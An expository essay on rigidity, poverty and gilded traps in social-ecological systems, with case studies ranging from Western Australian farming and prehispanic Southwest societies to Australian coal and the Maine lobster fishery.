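This squeeze is the feedback that maintains the trap. A farmer who makes no profit cannot afford to take land out of production or try other uses for it, so he works the soil harder, and the soil yields less without further inputs. An industry that supplies fertiliser, seed and advice grows to meet these needs and comes to depend on them. Allison and Hobbs compare the result to an industry with such large sunk costs that it continues to degrade its resource until nothing is left.

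They score potential as low because farming has turned a species-rich ecosystem into a specialised one with few species, and because degraded land and the loss of farms have left fewer sources of novelty. They score connectedness as high because producers and suppliers depend closely on one another. They also score resilience as high, because the ecosystem is already so impoverished that a further shock would change little.

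The decline is well documented, but the scores rest on judgement. None of the five variables measures connectedness or resilience, and the paper sets no threshold for calling either one high. Allison and Hobbs rate the region's resilience as high in their table, but they also write that the region has lost its ecological resilience and become vulnerable. Both statements can be true if the rating refers to the persistence of degraded, export-oriented wheat farming and the loss refers to the land's capacity to absorb shocks, but the table does not distinguish between these two meanings.

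### Brittle or resilient?

*Panarchy* describes the rigidity trap as highly resilient, but Fath and colleagues write that a rigid system is brittle and vulnerable to disturbance, which is also the standard account of the late conservation phase.

Janssen and Osnas, in *Adaptive Capacity of Social-Ecological Systems*, remove most of the contradiction by distinguishing a system's capacity to absorb the kinds of disturbance it regularly meets from its capacity to rebuild itself after the kinds of disturbance have fundamentally changed. They take the immune system as their model. Antibodies against last year's virus are very effective against that virus but may be useless against the next one, so a system can have the first capacity without the second.

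A rigid system is good at absorbing shocks but poor at rebuilding after them. Its reserves, rules and trained staff suit the kinds of shock it has faced before, and this specialisation removes the variety it would need to handle other kinds. Western Australian farming survived a century of droughts and price slumps, but its waterlogged subsoil could no longer soak up unusually heavy rain. Allison and Hobbs link floods in two river catchments, in 1999 and 2000, to this lost capacity to absorb water.

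Resilience can also depend on supplies that may run out. In Western Australia, a steady supply of new technologies and institutions holds off the effects of salt. Elsewhere, managers keep an ailing structure going by subsidizing it or consuming its reserves. Fath and colleagues compare this to feeding people by eating the seed corn, which delays the collapse but leaves less to rebuild with. *What Does Collapse Tell Us About Resilience?*, from the Baltimore Ecosystem Study, connects the front loop with the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's argument that each new layer of social complexity brings a smaller return than the last. A society that has committed its resources to such layers has little to spare when it faces invasion, unrest or the loss of a resource, or when its people move somewhere less burdensome.

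A rigidity trap can therefore last for a very long time if the shocks stay familiar and someone keeps paying for the measures that absorb them. It may also break down suddenly when a new kind of shock arrives or the payments stop. An observer cannot tell which will happen from how long a trap has survived, because a trap that will break down looks as stable beforehand as one that will last.

Fath and colleagues avoid the contradiction differently, by redefining resilience as the capacity to pass successfully through all four phases, including collapse. Under this definition, a system stuck in one phase is not resilient, however much disturbance it can withstand. The definition suits managers who want an organisation to renew itself, but it is less suitable for studying undesirable resilience because it excludes much of what such a study is about. They partly recognise this when they note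 that a component can be resilient in ways that work against the larger system.

### Too much control and too little

Carpenter and Brock (2008), in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps*, turned part of this argument into a formal model when few formal models of adaptive capacity existed. They define adaptive capacity as a living system's ability to adjust its responses to changing internal demands and external drivers. They use the model to study how this ability depends on the strength of control under fluctuating internal demands and external shocks.

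The rigidity trap is one extreme, in which strong controls reinforce themselves and prevent the flexibility that adaptation requires. In the model, this loss of adaptive capacity raises the risk of catastrophic breakdown. For example, a water authority might assign every engineer and every litre to a fixed routine. The routine would run smoothly in ordinary years, which would seem to justify making it even tighter. But the staff would have had no practice in doing anything else, and when the rains failed in an unfamiliar way, nobody would have the time or authority to try something new.

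The poverty trap is the opposite extreme, where loose connections and too little control prevent people from focusing ideas and resources on a problem. Farmers scattered across a valley may have several good ideas for saving water, but if no one can collect money, settle on one idea and hold the other farmers to it, each effort fades before it changes anything.

In this model, fluctuations in demand and outside disturbances generate pulses of adaptive capacity, and a pulse may become strong enough to move a system out of the poverty trap. A system in the rigidity trap, by contrast, may have lost the capacity to respond to a shock. Looser control should help a rigid system but harm one that is already too loose to act, so mistaking one trap for the other could make matters worse.

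Carpenter and Brock present the model as a building block for more detailed studies of particular regions, and it should be treated as no more than that. It shows that the verbal argument is coherent and that a single mechanism, the strength of control, can produce both traps. Testing whether any actual authority or valley behaves this way requires measuring control and adaptive capacity independently of each other.

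### Why systems lock at all

Scheffer and Westley (2007), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Rigidity*, address why evolution and competition have not removed rigidity if it is so dangerous. They observe that feedbacks produce alternative stable modes of behaviour in cells, minds and societies, and they argue that locking into one mode usually serves a purpose.

The chemical signals that control whether a cell divides fluctuate constantly. If the cell responded in proportion to them, it would keep starting to divide and then stopping partway. A lock prevents this by keeping the cell inactive below a threshold and fully committing it to dividing above that threshold, even if the signal then dips a little. The lake equation behaves the same way, though in a lake this benefits no one. With b = 0.52, an input that varies between 0.03 and 0.07 never switches the lake from one state to the other.

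According to Scheffer and Westley, much the same holds for the attitudes and behaviour of individuals and groups. Someone who reconsidered every commitment after each piece of news would finish little, and colleagues could not rely on them. A group with a settled way of working can act together without negotiating each step. But it also loses the ability to adjust, which it notices only when its situation changes and the lock that filtered out noise for years also filters out a warning.

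The argument is most convincing for cells, where natural selection has acted on enormous numbers of competing designs. It is weaker for societies, which are few and copy one another, and where an arrangement can survive because it serves the people with the power to keep it. A lock may therefore serve some members of a society without serving the society as a whole. Scheffer and Westley still give reformers a reason for caution, because the mechanism that blocks a needed change may also keep a hospital or a court consistent from day to day, and removing it would sacrifice that consistency.

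### The cycle as an equation

Gunderson and Holling wrote in *Panarchy* that they did not know what minimal mathematics would generate an adaptive cycle. Zwick and Hughes proposed an answer. They took an equation called the cusp catastrophe from the work of the mathematician René Thom, who studied how gradual changes in causes can produce sudden jumps in behaviour. Potential, P, settles where

P³ = n + sP, with n = (C + R)/√2 and s = (C − R)/√2

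Here C is connectedness and R is resilience, both measured from a midpoint, so that positive numbers are high and negative numbers are low. The term n pushes potential up or down. The term s determines whether two stable levels of potential can exist under the same conditions. If s is zero or negative, there is only one level. If s is positive and n is close to zero, there are two, with a threshold between them, as in the lake equation. Setting "low" to −1 and "high" to 1 gives these results:

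| Connectedness | Resilience | Stable levels of potential | Phase or trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 1.19 or −1.19 | conservation or release |
| low | high | 0 | reorganisation and growth |
| high | high | 1.12 | rigidity trap |
| low | low | −1.12 | poverty trap |

The equation fits *Panarchy* surprisingly well. Conservation and release have the same scores for connectedness and resilience and differ only in potential, and at those scores the equation allows two levels of potential. Collapse is the drop from the upper level to the lower one. The equation gives the right potential for both of the original traps but not for the lock-in trap, because it permits only high potential when connectedness and resilience are both high. Either the equation is too simple or the Western Australian scores describe two different systems at once.

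The equation also fails to distinguish reorganisation from growth, although potential should be high in reorganisation and low in growth. Zwick and Hughes fix this by replacing n with n(1 + s), which produces a second loss of potential at the right point in the cycle, but they admit that the fix is ad hoc.

Both endings of a rigidity trap are easy to reproduce. Suppose connectedness stays at 1 while resilience falls from 1 to −1. Potential rises only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.19. At the start, a shock that removes 1.5 units of potential does no lasting damage, because the system has only one stable level and returns to it. At the end, the same shock pushes the system past the threshold, and it settles at −1.19. The lower stable level appears when resilience falls below about −0.44, but this cannot be detected from the level of potential, so an analyst who judged an economy by its accumulated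 wealth would miss the change.

But resilience fell in this example only because that was assumed. Zwick and Hughes likewise choose the path of connectedness and resilience themselves, as an ellipse, and use the equation to calculate the matching potential. Nothing in the equation causes a system with high potential and connectedness to lose resilience, though that is the theory's central claim. On its own, greater connectedness raises potential. Carpenter and Brock's model goes further, because in it control itself reduces the capacity to adapt. Zwick and Hughes state that writing the cycle as an equation does not show how to measure its variables or justify applying it to any particular system.

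### Can the adaptive cycle be wrong?

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Few observations could contradict a theory based on the scores alone, because seven of the eight combinations count as a phase or a trap. The equation is stricter because it excludes the lock-in trap and the unnamed combination. Observing a lock-in trap would therefore contradict the equation but not the verbal theory.

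The verbal theory's claims about order and speed are riskier, and Allison and Hobbs set out to test the limits of the model on these points. They found two cycles in Western Australia, from 1889 to 1949 and from 1949 to 2003. An earlier study by Walker and others of the Goulburn Broken Catchment, a farming region in Victoria, had suggested that regional systems typically spend 75 per cent of their time in the slow front loop. By Allison and Hobbs's dates, Western Australia spent 40 of the 60 years of its first cycle there, but only 20 of the 54 years of its second. The second cycle's back loop, which the theory expects to be fast, had lasted 34 years by 2003 and was not over.

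This could be evidence against the cycle. Allison and Hobbs attribute it to the larger size of their region and to Kondratiev cycles, waves of boom and depression in the world economy that are said to last around 50 years. This explanation is weak because economists dispute whether Kondratiev cycles exist, and two regional cycles are very few to match against them. The match is also loose, since the wave that should coincide with the region's first cycle ended in 1937, twelve years before that cycle did.

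The classification of the region is just as flexible. In the chronology, Western Australia has been reorganising since 1980, which implies high potential and low connectedness, but in the diagnosis of the lock-in trap it has low potential and high connectedness. Allison and Hobbs reconcile the two by redrawing the boundary of the system. Farming looks adaptive if one considers only commodity production, but trapped once one includes depleted soil, pollution and population loss. It is legitimate to point out that resilience depends on what is included in the system, but a researcher who can choose the boundary afterwards can find a phase that fits.

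Defenders mostly reply that the cycle was never meant as a predictive model. Fath and colleagues call it a "powerful and useful metaphor", and Walker and colleagues use the word "heuristics" in the title of their 2006 paper. Berkes and Ross (2016) treat panarchy, the larger idea of cycles nested within cycles, as a framework for describing how people and nature are organised across scales. In his memoir *A journey of discovery*, Holling (2006) joked that his work had progressed to "learning less and less about more and more". He meant this partly as a defence, since he thought research on such broad questions must accept the unknown as inevitable and needs different rules for simplifying.

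The reply is fair but limited. A heuristic only has to lead people to ask better questions, and in Western Australia the idea of a rigidity trap drew attention to slow changes that rising wheat yields had concealed. But a heuristic is not evidence. Calling an institution a rigidity trap does not show that it will resist reform or that it is about to break. Anyone who uses the label to predict either outcome is relying on the stronger theory that its defenders have given up.

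Zwick and Hughes see a similar lesson in the history of catastrophe theory, which lost much of its reputation in the early 1980s after enthusiasts applied it without checking its assumptions. They accept informal uses of the theory that are tested against data, and perhaps also those that only describe the important features of a case well. They reject the claim that the mathematics must apply to a case when no one has shown that its conditions hold there.

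Parts of the theory can still be tested one at a time. Researchers could ask whether tightly controlled societies have less variety in their tools, crops or institutions, whether they cope as well as others with familiar shocks, and whether they suffer more from unfamiliar ones. They would have to choose the system, the measures and the dividing line between high and low before knowing how each case ended. Such a test needs several centuries of records for each of many societies, and archaeologists are among the few researchers who have them.

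## What makes societies rigid: infrastructure, investment and vested interests

Archaeologists have reconstructed several centuries of farming life in the dry US Southwest before the Spanish conquest. Some societies there reorganised when conditions worsened, while others persisted until they collapsed. Schoon, Fabricius and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis*, drew on five studies of the region and concluded that the people who needed change came to believe it would require greater and greater sacrifices. They attributed this to reinforcing feedbacks involving infrastructure, population, conformity and fear of outside threats. Groups that profit from the existing arrangement can increase those sacrifices further.

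### Why change comes to cost more

A sunk cost is money or labour that nobody can recover. A rational person would ignore it and weigh only future costs and benefits, but many studies have found that people stick to a course because they have already invested in it. Janssen, Kohler and Scheffer (2003), in *Sunk-Cost Effects Made Ancient Societies Vulnerable to Collapse*, offer this habit as one neglected reason why some societies failed to adapt, not as a general theory of collapse. They argue that people who had built a great deal in one place tended to stay there even when resources became scarce.

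Their model follows a resource near a settlement, such as game or wild plants. Baller, in a description of the model for Arizona State University, gives the equation:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − cHR/(R + h) + i

R is the amount of the resource, g its maximum growth rate and K the most the land can hold. H is the density of people, and c is the most that each person can consume. Consumption falls to half of c when the resource drops to h. The last term, i, is what arrives from elsewhere through trade and other networks.

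Suppose g, K and c are all 1, h is 0.1 and nothing arrives from outside. As density grows from 0.25 to 0.30, the level at which the resource settles falls from 0.68 to 0.50, but each person's consumption falls only from 0.87 to 0.83. Just above a density of 0.30, consumption exceeds regrowth and the resource runs down to nothing. A small remnant cannot grow back until density falls below 0.10, a third of the level at which the collapse began. Villagers who wait for a clear drop in their own consumption will therefore probably leave too late, and attachment to their houses and fields would delay them further. This result depends on h. If h equals K, as in the settings that Baller lists, the resource declines smoothly as the settlement grows instead of collapsing suddenly.

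Sunk-cost behaviour is hard to identify from ruins because staying can also be rational. An existing canal makes next year's crop easier to grow, so a farmer who ignored all past spending might still stay. *Overexploitation of Renewable Resources by Ancient Societies* uses the sunk-cost effect to explain why overexploitation seems to have been more common in societies that built larger structures. But large ruins are easier to find and date, so archaeologists are more likely to notice overexploitation around them.

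Bird, Bocinsky and Kohler (2021), in *Maize, Construction, and Population Changes*, designed a sharper test for sunk-cost behaviour in the Mesa Verde region. They compare the size of the area where maize could grow with population estimates and with tree-ring dates, which show when people cut timber for building. If people kept building at the same pace or faster while the maize area shrank, that would suggest sunk-cost behaviour but would not prove it, because they might have been housing refugees or building defences.

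Population growth makes it harder to leave a place. Infrastructure makes the place safer and more productive, so more people settle there, and the larger population then cannot feed itself without the infrastructure. In the Mimbres Valley of New Mexico, large villages drew people from other areas, who helped deplete the soil, plants and game. Also, as people occupy more of the land, a family that leaves its fields may not find others.

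Conformity helps people in large settlements cooperate, and it tends to reinforce itself, since newcomers and children copy what most people do. It also leaves a society with fewer alternatives to try. Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues (2008), in *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest*, add that hardship can make people more conservative. A malnourished farmer may rightly prefer a method with a low but predictable yield to a new one with a higher average yield, because a single failure could be fatal.

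Fear has a similar effect. According to Schoon and colleagues, people who feel threatened crowd together, keep to uniform customs and hold on to food they might otherwise have shared. Each response makes sense as protection, but together they weaken ties with outsiders who might later have taken people in.

Finally, some people may not want change. Those with the most power are often insulated from difficult conditions, as Hegmon and colleagues point out, so they have little reason to act and may have good reason to resist. But an institution can also get stuck without anyone profiting. Lustick (2011), in *Institutional Rigidity and Evolutionary Theory*, pictures the possible forms of an institution as a landscape in which height represents how well each form performs. An institution that changes only by small improvements climbs to the top of the nearest hill, which evolutionary theorists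 call a local maximum, and stays there even if there is a higher hill across a valley.

Lustick's main example is Japan, where ministries, banks and large companies worked closely together. Between 1960 and 1980, Japan's growth per head was nearly two and a half times the American rate. When property prices crashed in the early 1990s, the banks took huge losses to keep large firms in business, because Japan had no welfare state to support the unemployed. Lustick argues that experts understood the problem, but that real reform would have hurt more in the short run than continued stagnation.

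Lustick accepts that not every rigid institution is stuck on a local maximum and names vested interests as a rival explanation. Showing that vested interests are the obstacle requires evidence that some group expects to lose from reform even in the long run. When an institution is on a local maximum, people might refuse to take the first step even if all of them would eventually gain.

### Protection that creates exposure

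Robustness is the capacity to keep a particular output, such as the harvest, steady under particular shocks, such as dry years. The robustness–vulnerability trade-off is the idea that protecting against one class of shock creates exposure to another. Irrigation is the usual example. Nelson, Kintigh and colleagues (2010), in *The Cross-scale Interplay between Social and Biophysical Context*, explain that canals protect crops from ordinary dry years but can fail in a rare flood or drought. Canals also tie people to one place, where they may exhaust the soil and game, and support population growth that can eventually exceed the food supply.

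Suppose the fields in a valley can feed 1,000 people in a good year and 700 in a dry one, and the population stays near 700. Canals raise the harvest enough to feed 2,000 people in both kinds of year, and the population grows to match. Then a once-a-century flood buries the canals, and for one year the fields can feed only 700. Before the canals, the same flood would have left nobody hungry, but now 1,300 people have no food. The danger comes as much from how people respond to their new security as from the canals, because a population that had stayed at 700 would still have had enough to eat.

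Nelson and colleagues connect this to a result that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945. In a large class of simple control systems, a response that dampens disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. For example, villagers might plant enough extra each year to make up half of what they lost to the weather the year before, and by the same rule plant less after a good year. In a long drought that reduces every harvest by 10 tonnes, they lose 10 tonnes the first year but only 5 each year after. If the weather instead alternates between adding 10 tonnes and taking 10 away, their rule widens the swings from 10 tonnes above and below normal to 15.

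From this and their own cases, they propose a "folk theorem" that people can move vulnerability but never eliminate it. The claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Bode's result covers systems that respond by a fixed rule, whereas people can change the rule when it stops working. The folk theorem is also hard to refute, because every society is unprepared for some imaginable shock. Even if some vulnerability always remains, people may be able to reduce the total substantially.

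Schoon and colleagues note that societies often shift their remaining vulnerability from the present to later generations, from insiders to outsiders, or from one class to another. Around AD 1000, farmers on the Salt River in Arizona built a large canal system upstream of the existing ones. This secured their own water supply but may have left some downstream villages with too little water to grow a surplus.

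### Three transformations, scored

Hegmon and colleagues tested whether more rigid societies go through harsher transformations. They compared the end of the Mimbres Classic period (AD 1000–1130), the last century of the Mesa Verde region's villages (1200–1300) and the Hohokam Classic period in southern Arizona (1150–1450). They ranked the three cases from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest) on ten variables for the severity of the transformation and ten for the rigidity that came before it, with tied cases sharing a rank.

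Severity covered how many people were affected, how far they were displaced, how much their culture changed, and how much they suffered physically. Rigidity had three components. Integration combined the share of people in settlements of 50 or more, the size of those settlements, and the number and distribution of public buildings. Hierarchy combined differences between households, restricted access to public buildings, and unequal burials. Conformity combined the variety of decorated pottery and of house plans. The component averages below come from adding up the published ranks.

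| | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the region beforehand | 5,600 | 30,000 | over 40,000 |
| Average people per large settlement | 80 | 130 | 250 |
| Integration | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| Hierarchy | 1.17 | 1.83 | 3.00 |
| Conformity | 1.88 | 2.38 | 1.75 |
| Rigidity overall | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Severity of transformation | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The Mimbres people suffered the least harm. Some left the region, and others moved from villages into scattered hamlets. People returned to many of the villages within 50 to 100 years. Plant remains suggest possible food shortages before people left the villages, but the skeletons show no definite signs of malnutrition or disease, and there is little evidence of violence.

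Warfare was widespread in the Mesa Verde region in the thirteenth century, and attackers killed at least 41 people at Castle Rock Pueblo. About 10,000 people still lived in the main study area in 1260, but it was almost empty by 1280. Many of them probably moved to the northern Rio Grande, where they built very different villages and adopted new forms of religion. Their descendants are among today's Pueblo peoples.

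The Hohokam suffered for longer. At Pueblo Grande, a large site in what is now Phoenix, skeletons show iron-deficiency anaemia, loss of bone mass and shortened lives. People elsewhere in the region seem to have avoided such poor health. The population declined gradually, mainly because more people died, and by 1450 people had stopped using the irrigation system. Hohokam pottery and formal architecture disappeared, but some people stayed in the region, and their descendants still live there.

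Hegmon and colleagues conclude that rigidity and severity go together and the Hohokam were probably in a rigidity trap. They do not think the people of Mesa Verde were trapped for long, because nearly everyone left when conditions became bad enough. They suggest that the Hohokam had nowhere to go, since their contacts outside the area had shrunk and their canal system could not be moved, as it depended on nine natural reefs that raised the level of the river.

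The two rankings match perfectly, but with three cases this would happen by chance one time in six. The order of the top two also depends on which severity variables are included. The team could not score the Hohokam on three of them, so on those Mesa Verde could rank no higher than second, which lowers its average. On the seven variables that cover all three cases, the Hohokam score 2.36 and Mesa Verde 2.29. One of these seven is the number of people affected, and settlement size also counts towards rigidity, so a large society tends to score high on both scales. Without that variable, Mesa Verde scores slightly higher than the Hohokam, at 2.33 to 2.25. Mimbres stays well below both.

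The societies' rankings also differ across the components of rigidity. The Hohokam score by far the highest on integration and hierarchy but the lowest on conformity, the component closest to the theory's claim that rigid systems suppress novelty. Pottery explains much of this, because all three societies decorated theirs very uniformly. The scores therefore better support a link between harsh transformations and large, unequal, tightly settled societies than one between harsh transformations and the suppression of new ideas.

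Ill health raises a further difficulty, because much of the Hohokam's suffering came before the system ended. Hegmon and colleagues treat the endurance of such conditions both as a sign of rigidity and as a harm of the transformation, but it may be better to regard it as a harm of staying in the trap. The end itself was slow, and the Hohokam received the mildest score of the three cases for abruptness.

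### Canals and scattered fields

Nelson and colleagues ask how the Hohokam became so vulnerable when the Zuni, who also farmed dry land, did not. The Hohokam of the lower Salt River dug more than 500 kilometres of canals, the largest network in North America before Columbus. The river was usually reliable enough for two harvests a year, and by some estimates the valley supported 30,000 people. Some of its villages lasted for centuries.

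Villages that stay in one place for so long usually use up the wild plants and game around them, but trade long made up for the shortage. From about AD 800, people from across southern Arizona gathered for a ceremonial ballgame, and by 1000 about 190 villages had courts for it. At these gatherings, people from the irrigated valleys could trade with people from the uplands, probably giving corn and cotton in exchange for game, raw materials and crafts.

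The ballcourt network broke down around 1070, and archaeologists still debate why. Proposed causes include overbuilding of canals, a river that cut its bed below the canal intakes, and unrest in the north. Migrants from the uplands crowded into the irrigated villages, and the population of Pueblo Grande quickly doubled. Farmers intensified local production and ate a narrower diet. New local leaders held ceremonies on platform mounds behind massive walls, and may have controlled the canals and taken a share of the harvest. Between 1356 and 1384, when the population was near its peak, the river's flow varied in ways nobody had seen for over 500 years. The archaeological record shows no trace of people in the valley by about 1450.

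The equation for local resources can produce a similar sequence. With h at 0.1 again and trade supplying 0.05, a settlement with a density of 0.31 can hold its resource at 0.67. When the trade stops, no level of the resource is sustainable at that density. The resource then takes more than 30 units of time to fall almost to zero, although an unused resource could grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum in fewer than five. Outside support can therefore keep a settlement larger than its own land can sustain, and the decline after the support ends may be too slow for any one generation to see clearly.

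The Zuni lived along what is now the border between Arizona and New Mexico. Until the mid-1200s, most of their settlements had at most half a dozen households and lasted from a few years to perhaps 20. They watered their fields with runoff from slopes, floodwater and small ditches. When the water table, rainfall or growing season changed, they moved to a different kind of field or a different elevation, which got them through severe dry periods in 1120–1160 and 1275–1300. But they had to keep building new villages and maintain ties with the neighbours whose help they might need when they moved.

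The histories only partly support the conclusion Schoon and colleagues draw from the comparison, that diverse, flexible farming avoids traps and commitment to an efficient system leads into them. By 1300, almost all the Zuni lived in large villages of at least 150 rooms. Between 1350 and 1400, they moved about 50 kilometres downstream to a few irrigated towns. They stayed there for centuries, and people still live in one of the towns, Zuni Pueblo. They had accepted the same tie to place that is supposed to have trapped the Hohokam. Nelson and colleagues suggest that it did the Zuni less harm because each canal probably served only one town and because new religious societies brought members of different families together, which reduced conflict.

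Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers proposed them already knowing the outcome. The same is true of isolation, which they blame for part of the Mimbres people's difficulties. The Zuni also had little outside trade before the late 1300s and apparently thrived. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the Zuni's greater room to move, but an account that adds a new condition for each society will fit any three societies.

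Hindsight also affects how we judge the canals. They supported farming for about a thousand years, and an observer in AD 1000 would have had good reason to call them a success. The canal technology was much the same before and after 1070, but people had lost access to distant resources and to other places to live. The evidence therefore points to fixed infrastructure combined with lost alternatives as the cause of the decline, rather than infrastructure alone.

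### Looking beyond the Southwest

The three Southwest papers are not independent tests, because Margaret Nelson co-wrote all of them and they draw on the same research programme. Their data are also coarse. Hegmon and colleagues put the land that the Salt River canals could irrigate at over 16,000 acres, or about 65 square kilometres, while Nelson and colleagues put it at perhaps 650 square kilometres. Nelson and colleagues warn that new finds may change their reconstructions, and Schoon and colleagues accept that qualitative cases cannot formally validate a theory.

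*Critical perspectives on historical collapse* covers 12 societies under stress in different parts of the world. Seven went through a severe transformation, and five avoided breakdown through environmental, political or cultural resilience. These cases are consistent with the Southwest research in showing that stress alone does not determine what happens. They give less support to the idea that rigidity predicts how severe the change will be, because the outcomes were complex and unpredictable.

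A larger sample would help only if it also included rigid societies that survived. Studies of collapse tend to start from famous ruins, so they leave out tightly controlled societies that changed without disaster. The choice of cases also matters outside archaeology. As Tainter (2006) observes, claims that ancient societies outgrew their resources have entered current debates about conservation and economic growth.

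### Coal and the power to stay

In present-day cases of perverse resilience, such as Australian coal, researchers can at least see who profits. *The Political Economy of Addressing the Climate Crisis in the Earth System* (Phelan, Henderson-Sellers and Taplin, 2013) applies the term more widely, to the structural power of fossil fuel interests in the global economy. An industry has structural power when governments depend on its jobs, taxes and energy, and so protect it even without being lobbied. The paper describes this power as a resilient part of the economy that threatens the stability of the whole Earth system.

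Resilience research tends to neglect norms and power, so Phelan and colleagues combine it with the idea of hegemony, taken from followers of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. A group is hegemonic when others come to accept its interests as the general interest. This helps explain why workers and voters may defend an industry whose profits go mostly to others. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how resilient the industry is.

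However, some evidence suggests that Australia's coal industry is not very resilient. Pearse (2019), in *MSJ series*, wrote that declining coal production and serious challenges to new mines were already established trends, and that renewable sources were set to provide over half of the country's electricity by 2030.

The answer depends partly on which industry one means. The British Academy's *Towards a Just Transition from Coal in Australia?* stresses that domestic coal power and mining for export are fundamentally different industries, with different economics and politics. Cheap renewable power can close an Australian power station while foreign customers keep a mine open. Pearse's figure for electricity therefore shows that domestic coal power is declining, but it is little evidence about exports. A shrinking industry can also still have enough political power to delay policies that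 would make it shrink faster. To measure perverse resilience, researchers would have to estimate how much sooner coal would have declined without the industry's political influence.

### The gilded trap

The Maine lobster fishery differs in that the people in the trap are doing well. *Creation of a Gilded Trap by the High Economic Value of the Maine Lobster Fishery* (Steneck, Hughes and colleagues, 2011) defines a gilded trap as one in which attractive economic opportunities outweigh concern about the risks that come with them. Income supplies the reinforcing feedback, because the more a resource earns, the more people invest in it and the less they want to hear about its weaknesses.

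Cod and other large fish once ate many of the lobsters in the Gulf of Maine. By 1949, fishers had depleted the coastal cod, and lobsters later spread even into poor habitats that predators had kept them out of. Most of the lobsters' diet now comes from the herring that fishers use as bait. The catch per trap rose for 20 years even though the number of traps has grown more than tenfold since 1930, to over three million. Inflation-adjusted income from lobsters has increased by nearly 400 per cent since 1985.

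Meanwhile the fishing economy narrowed. Steneck and colleagues measured its diversity with the Shannon index, which ecologists normally use to count species by their abundance. They weighted each species by the value of its catch instead:

H′ = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of total value that comes from one species. The index would be 3.5 if 34 species each brought in the same amount, but it cannot exceed 1.2 if lobsters, one of the 34, bring in 80 per cent. The index for Maine fell by almost 70 per cent in about 20 years, and lobsters came to provide more than 80 per cent of the value. The next most valuable species, the soft-shell clam, provided 4.2 per cent, so fishers had few other sources of income from fishing.

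Steneck and colleagues base their warning on southern New England, where lobsters had increased for 16 years to record densities. Disease broke out in the unusually warm summer of 1998, and numbers in eastern Long Island Sound fell by more than 70 per cent. The water was warm enough to stress lobsters in 11 of the 12 years from 1998 to 2009, and in 2010 managers proposed closing the region's fishery for five years. Maine's lobsters are even more crowded, so disease could spread faster there, and its waters are also warming.

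High earnings hide this risk in several ways. Rising catches reassure fishers and managers that the stock is healthy, although catches rose in southern New England too. Banks lend on the assumption that the catches will continue, and many fishers have heavy debts on which they can make the payments only in good years. The older fishers who remember earlier collapses are retiring, and younger ones have known only growth. The Stockholm Resilience Centre lists such masking effects among the factors that make traps worse, along with delays between an action and its ecological consequences.

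In October 2008, the financial crisis reduced demand for lobsters, and the Canadian processors that bought about 70 per cent of Maine's catch shut down because the Icelandic banks that lent to them were insolvent. The price dropped to a record low of about $4.40 a kilogram while fuel and bait cost more than ever. Fishers were in financial trouble almost immediately, and the governor set up a task force the same month. The fishery's crisis passed quickly because markets recovered and the next two harvests set records. This shock to demand showed how little financial reserve the industry had. A disease that killed most of the lobsters would also prevent the large catches that helped the fishers recover in 2009.

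The argument is more convincing about exposure to a collapse than about how likely one is. Steneck and colleagues say that in a gilded trap a resource gains value as its ecosystem approaches a tipping point, but they infer the tipping point from a neighbouring region rather than measuring it in Maine. Limits on the size of lobsters that may be kept, and fishers' strong conservation ethic, also help explain why the stock is large. In 2019, eight years after the warning, Maine's catch was still worth $485 million. Fishers who had switched from lobsters to a more varied catch in 2011 would have lost several years of very good income, which is why it is so hard to persuade people to leave a gilded trap before the resource collapses.

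## Who decides that resilience is undesirable

Ecologists called Maine's lobster fishery a trap while its fishers were earning well. Calling it a trap also means judging that the income was not worth the risk, and no measurement can settle that. The lake equation cannot settle such questions either, because whether clear water is better than murky water depends on what people want from the lake.

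### What has to persist

Thorén and Olsson (2017), in *Is resilience a normative concept?*, define resilience as a system's ability to absorb a disturbance while keeping some property. To find out whether this definition contains a value judgement, they use the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between words that only guide action, such as "good", words that only describe, such as "small", and words that do both, such as "courage", which describes people and praises them. "Resilient" only describes, because it means the same thing in "resilient oppression" and "resilient democracy".

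Applying the definition still involves values, because someone has to choose I. Suppose floods force a coastal community to move inland. The community has collapsed if living in that place is what makes it the same community, but it has adapted if what matters is that its members stay in contact or stay well. One researcher treats large-scale displacement as often a sign that social resilience has broken down, while others describe the exodus from the American Dust Bowl as an adaptation to a changing climate.

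The Sámi of northern Europe are a harder case because their resilience depends on how Sámi identity is defined. If being Sámi is mainly about herding reindeer, their resilience is low, because outside economic interests have taken much of the land the herds need. If it is mainly about language, their resilience is high, because governments now recognise the Sámi languages and more people speak them. An official who chooses the second definition can report success while the rangelands keep shrinking. Thorén and Olsson cite a 2016 Arctic Council report that praised the people of Kiruna, a Swedish mining town, for their willingness to relocate for the mine. Critics of the report replied that such responses could equally be seen as the collapse and subordination of local communities.

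The choice of I would matter less if each system had only one correct description. The lake comes fairly close to this, since its two basins exist whether or not anyone cares about them. A society's regimes are harder to identify from its feedbacks, because many operate at once. Some sustain a language and others a livelihood, and knowing how each works does not settle which of these the community could lose and still be itself. A claim of undesirable resilience therefore requires someone to decide which feature to follow, and then whether its persistence is bad.

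### A secure supply chain

Food companies and many governments want supply chains that survive droughts, financial crashes and wars. In *Overcoming undesirable resilience in the global food system*, Oliver, Boyd and colleagues (2018) contrast this aim with that of transforming a food system that undermines many of the UN Sustainable Development Goals, the targets for poverty, hunger, health and the environment adopted in 2015. They argue that short-term security for a few vested interests can reduce longer-term benefits for society.

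Dornelles and colleagues describe how this can happen when multinational investors spread their risks by acquiring large areas of farmland in several parts of the world. Suppose a company gets all its grain from one region, where the harvest fails one year in ten. It then buys land in three more regions with the same failure rate and takes a quarter of its grain from each of the four. If the harvests fail independently, the chance of losing the whole supply in a given year drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of losing at least half of it drops to about 1 in 19.

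The families who used to farm the purchased land ate part of what they grew. Now they buy their food, so a year of high prices can leave them hungry even when the harvest on their former fields is excellent. Dornelles and colleagues list food insecurity, exclusion from power and biodiversity loss among the outcomes that such land purchases can worsen and make more persistent. The company's and the families' verdicts on the purchases are compatible, because the company judges them by whether deliveries continue and the families by whether they can eat.

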